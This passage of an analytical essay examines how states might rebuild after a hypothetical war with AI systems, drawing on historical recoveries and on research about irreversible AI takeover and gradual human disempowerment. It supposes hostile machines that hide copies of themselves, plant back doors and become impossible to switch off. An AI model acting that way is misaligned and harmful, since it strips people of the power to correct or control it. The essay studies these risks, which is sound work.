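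After a conflict with machines, a government might have good reasons to purge officials, since some might have obeyed forged orders, cooperated with the enemy or bought the systems that failed. Iraq's purge suggests removing people for what they did rather than the rank they held, and still paying those who lose their jobs.

### The disputed conflict trap

Economists disagree about whether war usually does lasting damage. In a 2008 study of 190 countries, using data from 1960 to 2001, Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena measured how far a country's output stayed below its pre-crisis path. After currency crises, banking crises or a deterioration in political governance, countries regained less than one percentage point of the loss within ten years. The lasting losses ranged from about 4 to 16 percent. Civil wars were the only crises after which output partly rebounded.

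This seems to fit the difference between property and institutions, since wars destroy buildings and worsening governance damages the rules under which people invest. But countries whose governance gets worse often have other problems that would have slowed growth anyway. The study also measures income, which can rise even where the state is weak, as it did in Iraq.

In 2003 Paul Collier and colleagues at the World Bank described a "conflict trap", arguing that war makes a country poorer and poverty makes another war more likely. *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) cites their estimate that a typical civil war leaves output 15 percent lower. They also produced the famous figure that nearly half of countries emerging from civil war return to it within five years. Astri Suhrke and Ingrid Samset later traced where that figure came from and reported that revised estimates by Collier and his colleagues were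 about half as high.

Miguel and Roland thought Vietnam was strong evidence against a poverty trap. They asked where bombing could cause lasting poverty if the heaviest bombing in history hadn't done so in such a poor country. But they tested whether bombed districts stayed poorer than other districts, not whether the country went back to war. They also pointed out that states whose institutions have collapsed, such as Somalia, don't collect the data such a study needs. Researchers therefore know most about the countries that were most likely to recover.

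Neighbouring Laos recovered less well. *Apocalypse Laos* finds that the legacy of American bombing held back economic growth, and unexploded bombs still make some farmland dangerous. Miguel and Roland also mention two conflicts that caused far less destruction but had lasting effects. Violence in Spain's Basque region reduced growth there, and the American race riots of the 1960s lowered black residents' incomes for up to twenty years. The amount of destruction is evidently a poor guide to how long the damage lasts, and continuing danger and hostility between neighbours may matter more.

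### An illustration of a point of no return

The idea of a trap can be made precise with a small calculation. It is an illustration and not an estimate, because all the numbers in it are invented. Let x be a state's capacity, where 1 is its level before the war and 0 means that nothing is left. Let d be the damage that an enemy does in each period, which might be a month or a year. The capacity in the next period is:

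x + 0.5x(x/0.3 − 1)(1 − x) − d

The middle term is how much capacity the state regains or loses by itself, and the 0.5 only sets how fast this happens. Repairs slow down as x approaches 1, because less remains to be fixed. When x is below 0.3, the term is negative, so the state loses capacity even if nobody attacks it. The reasoning is that a state without enough engineers, police and tax money can't replace what wears out.

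With no further damage, a state that has fallen to 0.5 rises to 0.58 in the next period and eventually recovers fully. One that has fallen to 0.2 drops to 0.17 and goes on falling. If a state at full strength suffers steady damage, the result depends on the rate:

| Period | Capacity with d = 0.10 | Capacity with d = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 12 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
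| 18 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 21 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| 23 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 24 | 0.88 | 0.26 |

This state can repair at most about 0.14 in one period, when its capacity is near 0.73. It can withstand damage of 0.10 a period indefinitely, but damage of 0.15 always causes it to collapse eventually. During that decline, it loses only about 0.01 of capacity a period between periods 6 and 12, so officials might reasonably think they had stabilised it. The state would be almost fully restored within seven periods if the attacks stopped after period 23, but it would never recover if they stopped after period 24.

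Continuing attacks also raise the point of no return, from 0.30 with no damage to about 0.54 with damage of 0.10 in each period. A state at 0.5 would recover if the war ended but collapse if attacks continued at that rate, even though a healthy state could survive them.

There are good reasons to doubt that real countries have such a threshold. In a later study, Davis and Weinstein looked for a similar threshold in data on 114 Japanese cities and eight manufacturing industries. If a large enough shock could tip a city into a different stable condition, some bombed cities should have stayed smaller or changed their industries. Davis and Weinstein found no support for this, and the typical city regained even the specific industries it had before. But those cities belonged to a country with a working government, so the study can't rule out a threshold for the government itself.

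The formula also doesn't allow a new state to form once capacity reaches zero, although the clans of Somaliland built a government after the old one had gone. And it assumes that a recovered state has all the resources it had before. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), which simulates civilisations over a thousand years, does not assume this. In its scenarios, technology can collapse and recover several times, but if each recovery restores only a small part of the resources, the next collapse comes sooner.

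### Lost skills, absent helpers and armed groups

A state could stay below such a threshold because the people who knew how to run it are dead or retired. In the 1980s American factories made a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for nuclear warheads. When more was needed years later, auditors found that the government had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experts had left. Engineers eventually made it again, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. Their new version had failed at first because the ingredients were too pure. The original had contained an impurity that mattered, though its makers hadn't known that.

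After the Khmer Rouge killed or drove out most of Cambodia's educated people between 1975 and 1979, the country could not repeat experiments until one worked, as a rich government at peace could. By common estimates, fewer than 50 of its roughly 500 doctors were left. The medical school reopened in 1980 with teachers from Vietnam, so the loss was long-lasting but not permanent.

In a country that relies on AI, some skills might disappear before the conflict starts. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop paying for training in work they expect machines to take over. A student who thinks software will soon manage the power grid has little reason to spend years learning to run it. If the software later becomes the enemy, the country will lack people who can run the grid without it. A government could pay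 some engineers to keep practising manual operation, though this would look wasteful in every year without a crisis.

Cambodia had Vietnamese teachers, and most of the failed states that recovered had similar help. The invented state above shows why this matters. At a capacity of 0.2, it loses about 0.027 a period without help. Outside help that added 0.03 a period would lift it past the threshold in eleven periods, after which it could manage alone, but help that added only 0.02 would never be enough. Rescuing a collapsed state may therefore take modest but sustained support, which even a badly damaged neighbour might be able to give if it had a reason to.

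Some people may also be better off if the state never returns. During Sierra Leone's civil war, rebels and some soldiers lived off diamonds and looting, and civilians called soldiers who also acted as rebels "sobels". A 1999 peace agreement put the rebel leader, Foday Sankoh, in charge of the commission that managed the diamonds, in the hope that he would earn more from peace than from war. Within a year his fighters took about 500 United Nations peacekeepers hostage, and peace came only after foreign troops intervened in greater strength.

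After a conflict with machines, the valuable things might be working generators, spare parts and safe places to live. A militia that controls the only transformer in a region has no interest in seeing a transformer factory open elsewhere. It might also exaggerate the remaining danger from machines, because people pay for protection only while they are afraid. Buying such groups off can work, as it did when Somaliland paid militiamen for their weapons, but the payment has to be worth more to them than what they gain from the disorder.

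### Emergency powers that stay in force

A government might regain its capacity and still keep powers it took during the war. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that the US federal government took on new powers in the world wars and the Depression and gave up only some of them afterwards. Tilly described a similar pattern in taxes. Higgs was more concerned with authority, and he thought each crisis also changed what people regarded as normal, so they objected less to the next expansion.

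Some emergency measures last for decades. Employers in the United States still deduct income tax from wages under a system that Congress introduced in 1943 to pay for the Second World War. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than forty years later.

Higgs's critics can point out that most of the wartime growth in spending reversed. Federal spending fell from more than 40 percent of national output in 1944 to about 11 percent in 1948, only slightly above its 1940 share. Higgs would answer that a law can give officials a great deal of power even if it costs little to enforce.

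Citizens can sometimes force a government to give its powers back. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 and kept them after the war. By then the police were used to demanding them. In 1950 a motorist, Clarence Willcock, refused to show his card. A court upheld his conviction but criticised the police for using a wartime law this way, and the government abolished the cards in 1952.

Willcock could argue that the war had ended, but after a conflict with software, a government could always say that a hidden copy of the enemy might still be running. Fixed expiry dates for emergency powers would help more than a promise to end them when the danger has passed, because officials would have to justify each extension. This would work only if an elected parliament still existed to refuse extensions.

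### Networks that nobody trusts

Proving that a working computer is safe is much harder than replacing a broken one. The computer scientist Ken Thompson explained why in a lecture published in 1984. Programmers write software as readable text, called source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions that a machine can run. Thompson showed how to alter a compiler so that it secretly added a back door to the program that checks passwords. He also made the compiler copy this change into any new compiler it translated. He could then delete every trace from the source code, so anyone reading it would find nothing wrong.

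David Wheeler later developed a test for such attacks. An engineer takes the clean source code of the suspect compiler and translates it with a second compiler from a different maker. This produces a program that should behave like the suspect compiler. The engineer then uses that program to translate the same source code again, and compares the result, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler. Under the right conditions, any difference shows that something is wrong. But the test is reliable only if the second compiler doesn't contain the same trick, and an enemy that had been in every network for years might have altered both.

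A country could protect itself by keeping old computers and copies of basic software in places that have never had a network connection. Rebuilding from these would be slow, and each bank, hospital and power company would have to decide when to trust the rebuilt systems. Until then, they might prefer to work on paper. People would also need to trust the data, and the Ukrainian registers show how much depends on an undisputed record of who owns what. Without one, a court might have to settle ownership from the evidence of neighbours, and its ruling would become the new record.

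People could go on distrusting networks after the danger had passed. If half of all firms refused to reconnect, the other half would gain less from reconnecting, since a payment system is useful only if others accept the payments. But people went back to banks after the collapses of the 1930s, once governments had guaranteed their deposits. A government might similarly promise to compensate anyone who lost money by using an approved network, though people would have to trust that it could and would pay.

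### Machines that people cannot switch off

A state might also recover with the help of the kind of machines that nearly destroyed it. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) explain that competition pushes firms and governments to hand decisions to AI, because doing so can cut costs and those that keep slower human decision-makers fall behind. They conclude that people would eventually hand over most important decisions, even if many would prefer not to. They expect such a takeover to be irreversible because AI abilities grow so much faster than human ones.

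Their argument assumes AI that does every economically valuable job better than people. A weaker system could also become hard to switch off if hospitals, water companies and food suppliers depended on it and nobody could still do the work by hand. Switching it off would then kill people immediately, while leaving it on would risk harm that might never come. Officials might put off the decision every year, and dependence on the system would grow each time.

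People can go on depending on a dangerous technology even after a disaster. The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986 was nuclear power's worst accident, but the Soviet authorities restarted the plant's three other reactors within about twenty months because the region needed the electricity. Ukraine shut down the last one only in December 2000, after Western governments had offered money for the closure and for other sources of power. Chernobyl also shows that this dependence can end when somebody pays for a replacement.

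Growiec and Prettner's prediction is less certain after a war with machines than in peacetime. Survivors might be frightened enough to accept a lower income to avoid AI, as some countries have done by giving up nuclear power. A country that refused AI alone would risk losing to a rival that used it, so the refusal would probably last only if the main powers could check on one another. If the war had destroyed most of the data centres and chip factories, a country would have years to rebuild with simpler machines before it had to decide about AI again.

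### Rulers who need neither workers nor soldiers

Even if the state recovered completely, its citizens might have no power over it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and markets serve people fairly well today for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The second is that they can't function without human work, which creates an incentive to keep people alive, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate the second reason because we have never lived without it.

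If machines did most of the work, a state would get its money from taxing AI profits and would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens were represented. The companies that earned those profits could use them to influence laws and public opinion, and so increase their profits further. All this could happen without any machine rebelling. Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

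In a machine conflict, the argument applies to the years afterwards. During the war a government might suspend elections and govern by decree. Rulers who had won with human soldiers and repair crews would later face people who expected something in return. In 1918, at the end of a war that had relied on millions of ordinary people, Britain nearly tripled its electorate. Rulers who had won with machines that obeyed them would face much less pressure, because strikes wouldn't stop automated power stations and robot soldiers wouldn't desert when they faced a crowd.

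The British case also shows that usefulness doesn't lead directly to power. Women had filled the munitions factories, but the law of 1918 gave women the vote only if they were over 30 and met a property condition. Many of the factory workers were younger and had to wait until 1928. Political campaigns and fear of revolution mattered too, and machines wouldn't necessarily remove those.

Oil states are the closest existing test, since their governments can fund themselves from a resource that takes few workers to extract. Several Gulf monarchies pay for generous services and give their citizens little say in government. Norway also has a lot of oil money but remains one of the world's most democratic countries. The usual explanation is that Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, so its citizens could decide who controlled the money. Researchers still disagree about whether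 oil generally harms democracy. If the order of events does matter, the most dangerous time for a country to become dependent on AI would be while its parliament was suspended.

Sienicki and Sienicki raise a different objection, that delegation alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment. People hand over decisions all the time and keep the right to take them back. To show that the loss is permanent, someone would have to explain why voters, courts and rival politicians could never reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues offer an explanation in which human economic, political and cultural influence all shrink together, and each loss makes the others harder to reverse. The steps are plausible, but nobody has yet observed the whole sequence. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, similarly describes several harms that make one another worse, and claims only that such a catastrophe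 is plausible enough to deserve more study.

The argument also doesn't apply while a government that has just fought machines still distrusts them all. During that time, people could insist on elections and on limits to what machines may do, though Kulveit and colleagues would expect competition between states to wear down such limits. An election that the government lost would show whether citizens had kept their power, because the machines that ran the police and the payroll would then have to take orders from somebody new.
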